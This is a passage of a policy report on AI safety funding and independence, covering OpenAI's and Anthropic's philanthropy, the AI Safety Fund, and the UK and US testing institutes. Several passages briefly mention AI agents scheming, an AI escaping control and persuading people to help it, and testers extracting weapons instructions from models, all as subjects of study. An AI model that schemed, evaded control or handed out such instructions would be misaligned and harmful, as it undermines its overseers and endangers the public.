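Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, runs the resilience programme. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, he writes that OpenAI's early team thought making AI benefit society depended mainly on solving the technical alignment problem. He still considers alignment critical but now thinks it is only part of what is needed. He compares AI to electricity, which became safe through insulated wires, circuit breakers, building codes and independent testing bodies such as Underwriters Laboratories.

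The programme begins with four areas. In biology, it aims to help prevent engineered pandemics, and it favours defences that work against any pathogen, such as protective equipment and indoor air cleaning. In cybersecurity, it plans to concentrate on important organisations that can't afford good defences, since large companies can pay for their own. In model safety, it aims to support independent evaluators, public infrastructure for checking models in use, and alignment research. To address the effect of AI on young people, it will begin by paying for independent research on learning, development and human connection.

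The list combines catastrophic risks with present harms. An engineered pandemic is a catastrophic risk, damage to children's development is a present harm, and cybersecurity and model safety include both. Hospitals need protection from attacks that already happen, but Zaremba also wants to prepare for security problems that only much more capable AI would create. Model safety covers whether today's systems are truthful and whether people could keep control of systems more intelligent than themselves.

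The mix seems deliberate. Zaremba says the areas lie where "large, near-term risks and immediate impact" meet, so he treats engineered pandemics as a near-term risk, like the risks chatbots pose to teenagers. This avoids the usual argument over whether to fund present or future problems, and lets one programme support work that helps with both, such as better tests of how models behave. But the Foundation has not said how it will divide the money between the four areas. Taylor's earlier list did not include cybersecurity, so the priorities were still changing within the programme's first few months.

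### From promise to payment

The Foundation's announcements mix money it hopes to spend with money it has already paid. The table separates the two as far as the public record allows.

| Stage | All programmes | AI resilience |
|---|---|---|
| Promised | $25 billion for curing diseases and AI resilience, with no deadline | No separate amount |
| Planned | At least $1 billion within a year (early 2026) | No separate amount |
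| Approved | $1 billion in the eight months to December 2026 | More than $130 million close to final in June 2026 |
| Paid | Several hundred million dollars by December 2026 | Unknown |
| Publicly announced | About $275 million in three announcements, from April to October 2026 | No list of grants by 1 November 2026 |

The approved and paid totals come from a New York Times report summarised by the Chinese technology outlet IT Home (2026). The Foundation's giving has sped up greatly since 2025, when it gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations. It has also reached its one-year target for approvals early, though $1 billion is only 0.6% of its assets.

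The three announcements cover $100 million for life sciences in April, more than $125 million for health data in September, and $50 million for community groups in October. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) names projects that will receive the health data money, including OpenADMET, which builds open datasets for predicting how the body absorbs drugs. According to the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026), the October grants went to 163 nonprofits in 35 states and Washington, D.C., and the nonprofits may choose any company's AI tools or none.

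None of this $275 million is for AI resilience. The safety programme is therefore the least visible part of the Foundation's giving, although the public has most reason to know who receives this money, because a recipient might be testing OpenAI's models or advising governments on how to regulate them. The delay may have ordinary causes, such as unfinished contracts, but five months passed between Zaremba's announcement and Manifund's November update.

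The programme also had very few staff. Manifund found three publicly named people working on resilience, or more than $43 million per person in grants under way in June. The Foundation was hiring a programme officer for model safety but offered no way to apply for safety funding, so outside researchers had to rely on a few staff noticing their ideas.

### Anthropic's three channels

Anthropic went public in November 2026 at $83 a share. A month earlier, it had created the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund and given it 846.8 million shares, or 5% of the company. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says the board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises 50% above a set baseline. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, cites a TechCrunch report that the baseline is the offer price. If so, the board could first add shares at $124.50 a share, when the extra 2%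 would be worth about $42 billion.

The Fund's value is the number of shares times their price:

846.8 million × $83 = $70.3 billion

Anthropic's employees provide the second channel. About half of them take part in a programme through which they pledge shares to charity and the company adds shares of its own. Longer-serving staff receive three matching shares for each one they pledge, and newer staff receive one. TechCrunch estimated that staff had pledged about $23 billion and that this would draw about $53 billion from the company, at a price of $95 a share. The average match is then about 2.3 to 1. If *p* is the proportion of pledged shares that earn the higher rate,

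3*p* + (1 − *p*) = 2.3, so *p* = 0.65

So about two-thirds of the pledged shares would come from people who joined early enough to get the better terms.

The third channel is the personal wealth of Anthropic's seven co-founders, who have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. At the offer price, the pledged shares would be worth $112 billion, leaving the founders about $28 billion. The pledges are not legally binding, and Anthropic describes them in its filing as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of what the founders intend. The founders have not decided who will receive the money or when.

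All these amounts depend on the share price, which moved a lot in the first weeks of trading. By 4 December, the shares stood at roughly $120, about 45% above the offer price, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026).

| Share price | Public Benefit Fund | Fund, staff pledges and match | Founders' pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| $83 (offer) | $70 billion | $136 billion | $112 billion |
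| $87.64 (23 November) | $74 billion | $144 billion | $118 billion |
| About $120 (4 December) | $102 billion | $198 billion | $162 billion |

In eleven days the Fund gained about $28 billion on paper, fifteen times what the private funders on Manifund's list expect to spend on AI safety in all of 2026. It could lose the same amount just as easily. The share price was within a few per cent of the level at which Anthropic's board could enlarge the Fund.

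### When the money could arrive

Nobody can spend most of this money yet. Under the lock-up that usually follows a public offering, most of Anthropic's existing shareholders have to wait up to 180 days before selling, until about mid-May 2027, though the lock-up could end earlier once the company has reported its first-quarter results. The founders may have to wait until November 2027, but could sell some of their shares around the 180-day mark. The Public Benefit Fund has no announced timetable.

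Charities may wait even longer for the money because many employees are likely to use donor-advised funds, which give donors a tax deduction immediately but let them choose the recipients later. The law doesn't require these accounts to pay out a minimum each year. Adam Nash expects this generation of donors to give quickly, though his company, Daffy, manages such accounts for Anthropic's staff and profits when they use it. The historian Benjamin Soskis also sees signs of urgency among AI donors, but observes that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". Both spoke to the Associated Press, whose story AsiaOne published as *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026).

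There seems to be no public commitment to spend any particular part of the money from the three channels on AI safety. Anthropic says its safety research has commercial value as well as public benefit, so it pays for that research inside the company. By this reasoning, the Fund would be a natural source of money for safety work that benefits the public but not Anthropic, such as tests by evaluators who might embarrass it. Anthropic has not said it will use the Fund this way, and the example it develops is help for workers who lose out because of AI.

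The charitable projects Anthropic has already announced are mostly about things other than AI safety. They include $200 million to study and respond to AI's effects on jobs, $50 million for nonprofits around San Francisco, and $150 million for Claude Corps, which places people early in their careers at nonprofits to help the organisations use AI. Fortune (2026) reports that the 400 or more participating organisations each receive $10,000 and free credits for Anthropic's model Claude. The credits may be useful to a food bank, but they also introduce it to a product it may later pay for. The OpenAI Foundation avoids this problem by letting recipients of its community grants choose their own tools.

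Anthropic's clearest outside spending on AI safety in 2026 is the $40 million it gave to Public First Action, a political group that campaigns for AI safeguards. The company has ruled out using the Fund's shares for lobbying or political donations, but that promise does not cover its ordinary budget.

Employees are free to choose AI safety, and some surely will. A small share of the windfall would be enough to transform the field. If employees directed 5% of the pledged and matched shares to AI safety, the total would be $3.8 billion at TechCrunch's price of $95 a share, about twice what private funders expect to give to the field in 2026. The 5% is hypothetical, and charities working on global health and animal welfare are hoping for the same money.

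### The AI Safety Fund

AI companies have jointly funded outside safety research before, on a much smaller scale. In October 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the AI Safety Fund, with a little over $10 million. Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences and two other foundations also contributed. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the four companies founded, published the announcement as *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*.

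The fund's design had some sensible protections. Four competitors and several philanthropists shared the cost, so no company was the only funder. An outside nonprofit, the Meridian Institute, ran the fund and began the first round of grants in April 2024 (Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*). But in June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing, and the Forum took over the fund, so an organisation the companies had created now managed grants for independent research about them.

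The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists the second round of grants, in December 2025. Eleven projects, chosen from more than 100 proposals, shared just over $5 million, an average of about $460,000. Apollo Research received money to build monitors that detect scheming, in which an AI agent secretly pursues goals of its own. The nonprofit SecureBio is testing whether agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm, and a team at the University of Illinois is studying the cybersecurity risks of agents that operate computers. The fund had also invited work on synthetic content, such as faked images and video, but the topic does not appear in any of the eleven project titles.

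The process was slow. The fund asked for these proposals in late 2024, about a year before it announced the grants, and the change of manager probably added to the delay. The projects look relevant, but it is hard to judge what the fund has achieved because the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page describes two rounds of grants and reports no research findings. The remaining money is for narrowly defined projects on urgent obstacles to AI safety and security.

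The fund's size is a better guide to the companies' priorities than its list of projects. The $10 million had to cover the research priorities of four companies and their partners for more than two years. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent that much on research and development in less than five hours, on average.

### The case for taking the money

Zaremba argues that AI companies already spend heavily on model safety, but that the problem also needs independent institutions. These institutions need funding, and if the companies' owners and founders hold much of the field's new wealth, evaluators who refuse their money could have a fraction of the budget of the companies they examine. People who have built the most advanced models may also be better than most donors at recognising useful experiments.

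Scale is the strongest part of this argument. One per cent of Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, at the December price, would be about $1 billion, as much as Coefficient Giving expects to spend on AI in 2026. That money could give the field a second funder of the same size, which would matter to groups that Coefficient Giving has turned down or that do not want to depend on it.

The argument from expertise is weaker, because companies can share knowledge without paying anyone. An evaluator needs access to models and to the people who trained them, and a company could offer both to a group it doesn't fund. Company money is also no longer the only large source. Coefficient Giving would probably fund many of the best evaluators anyway, so a company's grant may change less than its size suggests.

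Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, defends company philanthropy in more general terms, saying she hopes that others, public or private, will learn from experiments such as Claude Corps and build on them. The philosopher Peter Singer calls the expected giving a "once-in-a-lifetime kind of opportunity", but he is talking about extreme poverty. A charity that distributes vaccines can take the money at less risk than an AI evaluator can, because it does not have to publish findings about Anthropic.

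### The case against

An evaluator that depends on money from the company it examines has a reason to be lenient, even if the company never threatens it. If a grant comes up for renewal every year, staff can guess which findings would make renewal harder, and they may choose safer questions without noticing. Apollo Research has tested OpenAI's models and has also received a grant from the AI Safety Fund, to which OpenAI contributed. Nothing suggests that the grant affected Apollo's work, and the fund's many donors reduce the risk, but readers of a reassuring report would have to trust that the funding had not influenced it.

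Funders that hold shares in AI companies face a similar conflict. Every one-dollar change in Anthropic's share price changes the value of the Public Benefit Fund by $847 million. If an evaluator found a flaw serious enough to frighten investors, such a funder could lose far more than the evaluator's whole budget.

Suppose a group spends $10 million a year and gets $4 million of it from people whose wealth is in AI shares. If the shares lose 80% of their value and these donors keep giving the same fraction of their wealth, their contribution falls to $800,000 and the group loses 32% of its budget. If the shares fell because an AI system had caused a disaster, the group would lose this funding when the public most wanted an independent investigation.

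The OpenAI Foundation is better protected against a fall in share prices than smaller donors because it gives away so little of its wealth. After an 80% fall it would still own about $33 billion, enough for grants of $1 billion a year for three decades. It might struggle to sell shares in a crash, but it would not have to cut its safety programme.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Anthropic's filing plays down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, in order to sound like a normal company. If he is right, a fund owned by Anthropic might be less likely to support groups that describe the danger more bluntly, particularly those that want to stop the development of superintelligence. MIRI, for example, would be an awkward group to fund for a company whose business plan depends on building more powerful AI.

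Taking money from AI companies also has a political drawback. After Anthropic announced the Public Benefit Fund, Taylor Budowich, a former White House official, mocked its staff's "insane beliefs" about charity, quoting a 2010 blog post in which Dario Amodei compared how bad it is when an adult dies and when an infant dies. The attack had little to do with AI safety, but a policy group funded by Anthropic could expect opponents to treat its advice as Anthropic's.

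### How independent can company money be?

The OpenAI Foundation has its own board and legal duties, which in principle let it put its mission ahead of OpenAI's profits. Unusually, the charity controls the company. This gives it real power over OpenAI's conduct, but makes it poorly placed to judge neutrally which researchers should scrutinise the company. Several of its senior staff also come from OpenAI, including its director of operations, its head of work with civil society and Zaremba, but Jacob Trefethen, who runs the life sciences programme, came from Coefficient Giving.

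Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund has less separation, since the company owns it outright. The best protection is in the governance of the company itself. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust whose trustees should have no financial stake in the company and who elect most of its board. Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and it looks to him more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. Anthropic has promised more detail on how it will govern the Fund, but until it provides that, nobody outside the company can say who would approve a grant to one of its critics.

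A group with many donors can more easily withstand losing one of them. This works less well if the donors' wealth rises and falls together, as that of Anthropic's employees would. Even Coefficient Giving's main donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, have a connection to Anthropic. Moskovitz was an early investor, and a spokesperson told the New York Times that he and Tuna moved their stake to an undisclosed nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit personally. It is unclear whether that stake funds any AI safety grants.

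The Astralis Foundation accepts no money from major AI companies or their employees, or from governments or political parties active in AI policy. More than a dozen donors in several countries fund it, and none is dominant. It mainly supports work in Asia and Europe and is considering grants for the oversight of AI companies, where this independence would be most valuable.

Astralis shows that a funder can refuse company money and still operate on a serious scale. But its budget is much smaller than even a small part of Anthropic's pledges, and refusing employees' money may cost it more than refusing the companies' own. The policy bars donations even from an employee who thinks their employer is reckless, but perhaps not from a wealthy investor in the same company, since Manifund's description of the policy doesn't mention investors.

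The conflict of interest also varies with the work. A respirator works just as well whoever paid for it, so the OpenAI Foundation's biology grants need little protection from OpenAI's influence. Its research on young people and model safety needs much more, because the findings could show that OpenAI's products cause harm. For such work, a large grant paid in advance would be safer than yearly renewals, since the Foundation could not take it back after an unwelcome report. The Foundation could also let an outside body choose the recipients, as the AI Safety Fund did at first, if that body had enough money of its own to survive.

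## The UK AI Security Institute: dropping bias from a public remit

The British government funds the UK AI Security Institute, so the institute does not need grants from OpenAI or Anthropic to test their models. This protects it from financial pressure from those companies but leaves it open to pressure from ministers, who can change what it works on. In February 2025, ministers renamed it from the AI Safety Institute and said it would not focus on bias, one of the harms it was set up to study.

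### What the government promised in 2023

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the Institute a week before hosting an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, said it would explore every kind of risk, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme. He argued that AI companies should not judge the safety of their own systems and that only governments could properly assess risks to national security. He called the loss of human control over AI the most unlikely danger and told people not to worry about it. When the Institute opened in November, the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* repeated the promise to study bias and misinformation.

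The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which ran the Institute, published a fuller plan the same month. DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) listed four areas for early evaluations:

- abilities that criminals or terrorists could misuse, such as help with cyberattacks or weapons
- effects on society, including privacy harms, manipulation, "biased outputs and reasoning" and systemic discrimination
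- the strength of the safeguards that companies build into their models
- abilities that could lead to loss of control, such as deceiving human operators

The plan also suggested that the Institute might develop ways to check training data for bias. But the Institute would not regulate companies, declare any system safe, or be responsible for decisions to release a model.

### The letter and the statement

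Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government elected in 2024, announced the institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Ten days later he explained the change to Parliament in two documents that differ from each other.

In a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the Institute "will not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech". He called this a change and said it matched what the public expected of such a body, though he cited no evidence of those expectations. In *AI Security Institute*, a ministerial statement made the same day, Kyle (2025) said the new name reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on". He added that its work "doesn't centre on freedom of speech, or deciding what counts as bias and ...".

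The letter announces a decision about the future, but the statement suggests there was nothing to decide. The statement also makes the work easier to abandon by implying that a team of AI scientists would have to decide what counts as discrimination, which few people would want. British equality law already defines discrimination, and the Institute could have tested models against that definition.

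Both documents gave the Institute a new criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office. Both also warned that AI models themselves might be dangerous, as well as the people misusing them. Some early coverage missed this warning. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, thought the Institute no longer seemed focused on AI running out of control, and linked the change to Britain's wish to stay close to the Trump administration. Britain and the United States had both refused to sign a declaration on AI at a Paris summit that week. The political motive is plausible but unproven. Meyer turned out to be wrong about loss of control, since the Institute's work on it grew.

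### Was bias ever a priority?

A DSIT spokesperson told the technology news site UKTN that bias and freedom of speech "have never been priorities for the Institute" (*AI Safety Institute rebrand is a 'downgrade' of ethics standards*). Ian Hogarth, the Institute's chair, said its focus had been on security "from the start", according to The Independent's *Rebranded AI Security Institute to drop focus on bias and free speech*.

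The 2023 plan contradicts the spokesperson, because DSIT listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination under the heading "Evaluation priorities". The Institute also acted on this part of its remit. Early in 2024 it announced that Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, would join as research director to lead its work on societal impacts. It later invited grant applications on societal risks, which Meyer notes included the danger of AI reinforcing biases in transport or emergency services.

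Hogarth's version is easier to defend. The AI Security Institute's first published tests of leading models, in May 2024, covered cyberattacks, chemistry, biology, the abilities of AI agents and the strength of safeguards, but not bias. Bias had been one item within one of four areas, and the Institute seems to have put most of its early effort into the other three. So the government misstated what it had promised, though its account of what the Institute had mostly done was roughly right. An accurate announcement would have said that the Institute was dropping its work on bias, which it had barely started.

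### Who else would look for bias

Andrew Dudfield, head of AI at the fact-checking charity Full Fact, called the change a "disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations". He argued that security and transparency support each other, and that if the government stopped examining what data goes into AI models, it would leave decisions about that data to the largest internet companies.

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, said in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* that it was unclear whether anyone still had a plan to deal with harms the government had promised to tackle. He pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that neglecting such problems could turn the public against AI. In its 2023 plan, DSIT had said that evaluations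 of societal harm would build on work by the Ada Lovelace Institute and other bodies.

Kyle replied that other parts of his department were dealing with bias. He named the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which funded ways to reduce discrimination by AI systems, and the department's work on AI assurance, services that check whether an AI system is fit for use. The spokesperson added that the government was helping regulators keep up.

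There is a good argument for leaving bias to regulators. The Dutch tax authority, for example, used a risk-scoring system that helped to single out thousands of families wrongly accused of childcare benefit fraud. Testing the most advanced AI models would not have caught this, because the harm came from how an agency used a fairly simple system on particular people. A regulator with legal powers over that agency is better placed to find such harm than the Institute, which has no such powers.

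The argument weakens as more employers and public bodies build their tools on the same few models. If a model rates one group's job applications slightly lower, every recruitment tool built on it may do the same. One test before release could be much cheaper than hundreds of investigations afterwards, and the Institute sees leading models before almost anyone else outside the companies that develop them.

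The replacement was also very small. The Fairness Innovation Challenge offered up to £400,000 in total when it opened in October 2023. The Institute's budget is now £66 million a year, about 165 times as much. Kyle could truthfully say that his department worked on bias elsewhere, but the Challenge, his main example, is little evidence that it did much.

### What changed in practice

The Institute's staff, grants and publications mostly show it growing quickly in directions it had already chosen. They should show a break in 2025 if the renaming had turned it away from a large body of work on bias.

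| | Before the renaming | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | 23 in early 2024, more than 30 by May 2024 | More than 100 by March 2026 |
| Money | £100 million for the taskforce that became the Institute | £66 million a year, with an extra £120 million announced in October 2026 |
| Model tests | First results published in May 2024 | More than 30 models tested in total by March 2026 |
| Grants | £8.5 million planned for research on systemic safety | £5 million Challenge Fund, and the Alignment Project |
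| Bias | Listed among evaluation priorities and invited in grant applications | Outside the Institute's focus |

The Institute has tested more than 30 models (DSIT, 2026), but that total includes models tested before the renaming, so it cannot show how much testing sped up. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) gives the figure of an extra £120 million. If the Institute spent this evenly over three years, its annual budget would rise from £66 million to £106 million.

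The shift away from bias is clearest in the grants. According to Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details*, the first £4 million of the systemic safety money was to pay for about 20 projects. Systemic safety means protecting the institutions and services that depend on AI, which can include research on discrimination. The Challenge Fund, which came after the renaming, offered up to £200,000 per project. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* describes its subjects as misuse, the protection of critical systems and public confidence in AI.

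The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the Institute's staff found major safety gaps in every leading model they tested, and got AI systems to share instructions for making chemical and biological weapons. These findings are useful, and private testers would struggle to produce some of them without the secret information governments hold about weapons. But finding a gap reduces risk only if the company closes it, and outsiders can rarely tell how much a company changed because of the Institute.

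In November 2026 the Institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), also raised concerns about the pace of AI in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), they believed, with great uncertainty, that AI's abilities could grow faster than people's ability to control it. They saw "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. Burnham quoted the letter to a parliamentary committee and said he wanted an international agreement on AI in 2027. Three years earlier, Sunak had described loss of control as a remote possibility.

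Parliament has found the Institute harder to reach. Byrne (2026), who chairs the Commons Business and Trade Committee, complained in September that the Institute had taken almost two months to answer his committee's July request for a meeting, and had then proposed a date when the committee's members would be away. The committee wanted evidence for an inquiry into AI and the future of work, a subject on the edge of the Institute's remit. Burnham's government was also reorganising the departments responsible for science and technology. Computer Weekly quoted the peer Lionel Tarassenko, who expected this to take 12 months, or about three generations of leading AI models. The reorganisation also unsettled the arrangement Kyle had offered his critics, which relied on other teams in the old department.

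### Persuasion, emotional reliance and crime

After the renaming, the institute's remit still covered both present harms and catastrophic risks. Kyle gave more attention to fraud and to child sexual abuse material made with AI, and loss of control stayed in the remit. The harms he removed were mostly unintended, such as a recruitment tool favouring men.

Some unintended harm stayed in the remit. The AI Security Institute still lists among its research areas "Human Influence", the use of AI to change people's views or reduce their independence. It also studies how society can cope as important services come to rely on AI. Summerfield, whom the Institute had hired to study societal impacts, remained research director after the renaming.

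The largest study in this area, which the AI Security Institute announced on its website, appeared in *Science* in December 2025. Nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with one of 19 language models, and the researchers measured how far their opinions moved. Training a model to persuade, or prompting it to fill its answers with facts and evidence, made it more persuasive by a much larger margin than tailoring its arguments to the individual. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

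That result is about misinformation, the other social harm Sunak had named, but it is also relevant to catastrophic risk, because an AI system that escaped human control might need to persuade people to help it. The Institute could therefore justify the experiment under either its old name or its new one.

Emotional reliance is harder to describe as a security problem. In its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, also from December 2025, the Institute reported that a third of about 2,000 people surveyed in Britain had used AI for emotional support or social contact in the past year, and 4% did so every day. When a popular companion service broke down, its users posted more messages describing withdrawal-like symptoms such as anxiety and restlessness. Most people who confide in a chatbot probably come to no harm, and a survey of use doesn't measure how many are harmed. The research is closer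 to the psychological effects that the 2023 plan had promised to study than to chemical weapons.

These studies give less reason to fear that the Institute would stop studying social harm altogether. They also make dropping bias look more like a political choice than a scientific one. An organisation that can measure whether a chatbot shifts people's opinions can also measure whether it treats them differently by race or sex, and the second experiment would usually be cheaper.

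### Sexualised images from Grok

In 2026 Anneliese Dodds, a Labour MP, told the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, that the Institute's testing before release had not stopped Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, from producing over 3 million sexualised images. She asked whether Britain should reconsider its voluntary system. The figure matches an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which extrapolated from a sample of images that Grok posted over 11 days around the start of the year.

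Narayan replied that many of the images were already illegal and that the government would enforce the law, according to Westminster Brief, which republishes parliamentary debates. Kyle had described the same division of labour, in which the Institute studies models and regulators deal with harm. Ofcom, the communications regulator, opened an investigation in January, after people had already been harmed. A regulator that acts on complaints can punish a company and make it change its product, but it cannot stop a large number of images from being made first.

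It would be unfair to blame the decision to drop bias, because sexual images of children and of women who never consented are crimes and so fall within even the narrower remit. Better testing might not have helped either, since the Institute can warn a company about a dangerous feature but has no power to delay its release, which was Dodds's real complaint.

The system also depends on companies letting the Institute see their models. In June, a minister told the House of Lords that the Institute was one of only a few organisations with early access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). By September, the *Financial Times* had reported that Anthropic withheld its latest model, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. Because the Institute is publicly funded, a company cannot cut its budget,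 but it can still refuse the Institute access. A law requiring access would do more for the Institute's independence than another budget increase.

### Inspect

Inspect is the Institute's software for running evaluations, which it made open source in May 2024.

An evaluation in Inspect has three main parts. A dataset holds the tasks, usually with correct answers. A solver presents each task to the model, either as a single question or as an agent task in which the model runs commands and reads the results. A scorer then marks the outcome by comparing it with the correct answer or by using another model to grade it.

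Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model can break into computers. Inspect can start a sandbox, a sealed-off environment containing an invented company's server, and let the model attack the server. The model succeeds if it finds a secret phrase stored there. If the sandbox works, the model can't reach any real system. Inspect records every step, so the researcher can see whether an attempt failed because the model lacked skill or because a tool was broken.

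It also estimates how much a score might vary by chance. If a model completes a proportion *p* of *n* tasks, the standard error of its score is roughly

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

If a model completes 60 tasks out of 100, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, so its true success rate could easily be anywhere from 50% to 70%. If a rival completed 66, these totals alone would not show that it was better.

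DSIT calls Inspect "an international reference point", but DSIT paid for it, so the list of users is better evidence. METR and Apollo Research both adopted Inspect although they already had their own software. Epoch AI uses it for benchmarks. The Institute's American counterpart has a test of whether attackers can hijack AI agents, which it adapted to run on Inspect. Shared software lets these groups repeat one another's tests and saves each of them from building and maintaining its own.

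Releasing a tool like Inspect carries much less risk than releasing a model's weights, because it only gives people a way to test models they could already use. The Institute has found that dangerous abilities spread quickly through open weights. Two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models had four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. This narrowing gap makes it more important to find protections that last after release. The Institute has worked with the nonprofit EleutherAI on one, filtering dangerous material out of training data.

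Releasing Inspect still carries some risk. The code that lets a model act as an agent might help someone build a more capable agent, although companies already sell better ones. Developers could train on published test questions and get scores that overstate their models' abilities. Questions about making a pathogen could be dangerous in themselves. The Institute can avoid the last two problems by publishing the software and keeping its most sensitive questions private. MIRI could not divide its theoretical research this way, because it feared releasing the ideas themselves.

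### The Alignment Project

The Institute also funds outside research through the Alignment Project, which it launched in July 2025 with £15 million for work on how to keep advanced AI systems under control and acting as people intend. The project's partners included the Canadian government's AI safety institute, Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services, which offered computing time. OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026, and the total passed £27 million. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total.

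Grants usually range from £50,000 to £1 million. The first round went to 60 projects in eight countries. Dividing all £27 million among them would give an average of £450,000, but the Institute planned a second round, so the true average is probably lower. The project tries to attract people from outside the usual AI safety groups, including mathematicians, economists and cognitive scientists. That could help a field short of experienced researchers, but it also carries the risk MIRI's reviewers worried about, that clever theoretical work may have no bearing on the systems companies build.

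The design addresses part of the objection to taking money from AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic help pay for the grants, but a public body runs the selection, and there are enough other backers that no company dominates. A researcher whose results embarrass OpenAI would not have to ask OpenAI for a renewal. The Institute is in a more awkward position, since it now relies on the same companies for some of its grant money as well as for access to their models.

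The Institute also lost its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, to Resolution, whose grant from Coefficient Giving is several times the size of the whole Alignment Project. The government can start a research programme and attract good people to it, but it will struggle to keep them when philanthropists can pay so much more. The Institute can still offer a broad programme. Researchers on sixty small projects may find an approach that one large organisation would have overlooked, and public money can support them even if no donor finds their work exciting.

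### The American institute

The United States founded an AI Safety Institute in November 2023, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, four months after the British change. Like Kyle, he directed it towards cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. He went further than Kyle by presenting the change as an end to regulation and censorship imposed in the name of safety. By October 2026 it had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because President Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence".

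The two governments treat bias differently. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for NIST to remove references to misinformation and to diversity, equity and inclusion from its guidance on AI risk. It also called for the American centre to check Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points. That September the centre reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as the American models it compared them with. The centre had thus stopped working on discrimination against groups of people and started testing foreign models for political slant. Its known work in late 2026 is mainly about dangerous capabilities, and nothing suggests that it has resumed work on fairness.

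Kyle's decision looks more restrained, since he told the Institute to leave freedom of speech alone and did not ask it to look for political bias of any kind. Testing a model for foreign propaganda can be legitimate, since millions of people may use it. But a government that checks only its rivals' products for slant will learn nothing about slant in products from its own country.

The American centre is also far poorer and less stable. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British one. The government hired a director in April 2026 and dismissed him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now acting director. In June the House science committee approved a bill to establish the centre in law and authorise money for it, according to Roll Call's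 *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

The centre has stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems perform, and in August Congress began asking why. The centre still helps publish testing methods. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes a new benchmark for chemistry risks that Scale AI developed with the centre. In November the centre asked for comments on draft guidance, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is how much an AI system improves someone's ability to do something, such as make a weapon. Good methods help other testers, but the public can't see what the centre finds when it uses them.

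Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) describes a plan for three senior officials at the US testing centre to report to two White House advisers. Supporters hope this will bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. Critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress findings that embarrass American companies. British ministers have similar power over the AI Security Institute, which is part of the government and has no legal independence. So far they have used that power openly to narrow the Institute's remit, and the Institute has kept publishing its research.

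## Humanity AI: funding for present harms, and whether catastrophic risk crowds it out

The British and American institutes that test AI models no longer look for discrimination, which leaves that work to universities, regulators and charities. Many of these charities rely on a few large foundations. In October 2025, ten foundations launched Humanity AI and committed $500 million over five years to giving the public more influence over AI. That averages $100 million a year, about a tenth of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026.

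The founders of two organisations that Humanity AI supports have argued for years that talk of extinction takes money and attention away from people whom AI already harms. Others complain that concern about today's harms leaves the largest risks neglected. Researchers have tested parts of this dispute, but no one seems to have directly measured whether funding one cause reduces funding for the other.

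### What the ten foundations pay for

The members are the Doris Duke, Ford, Lumina, Kapor, MacArthur, Mellon, Mozilla and Packard foundations, Omidyar Network and the Siegel Family Endowment. The launch announcement from the MacArthur Foundation lists five areas:

- democracy, including the protection of rights and freedoms
- education
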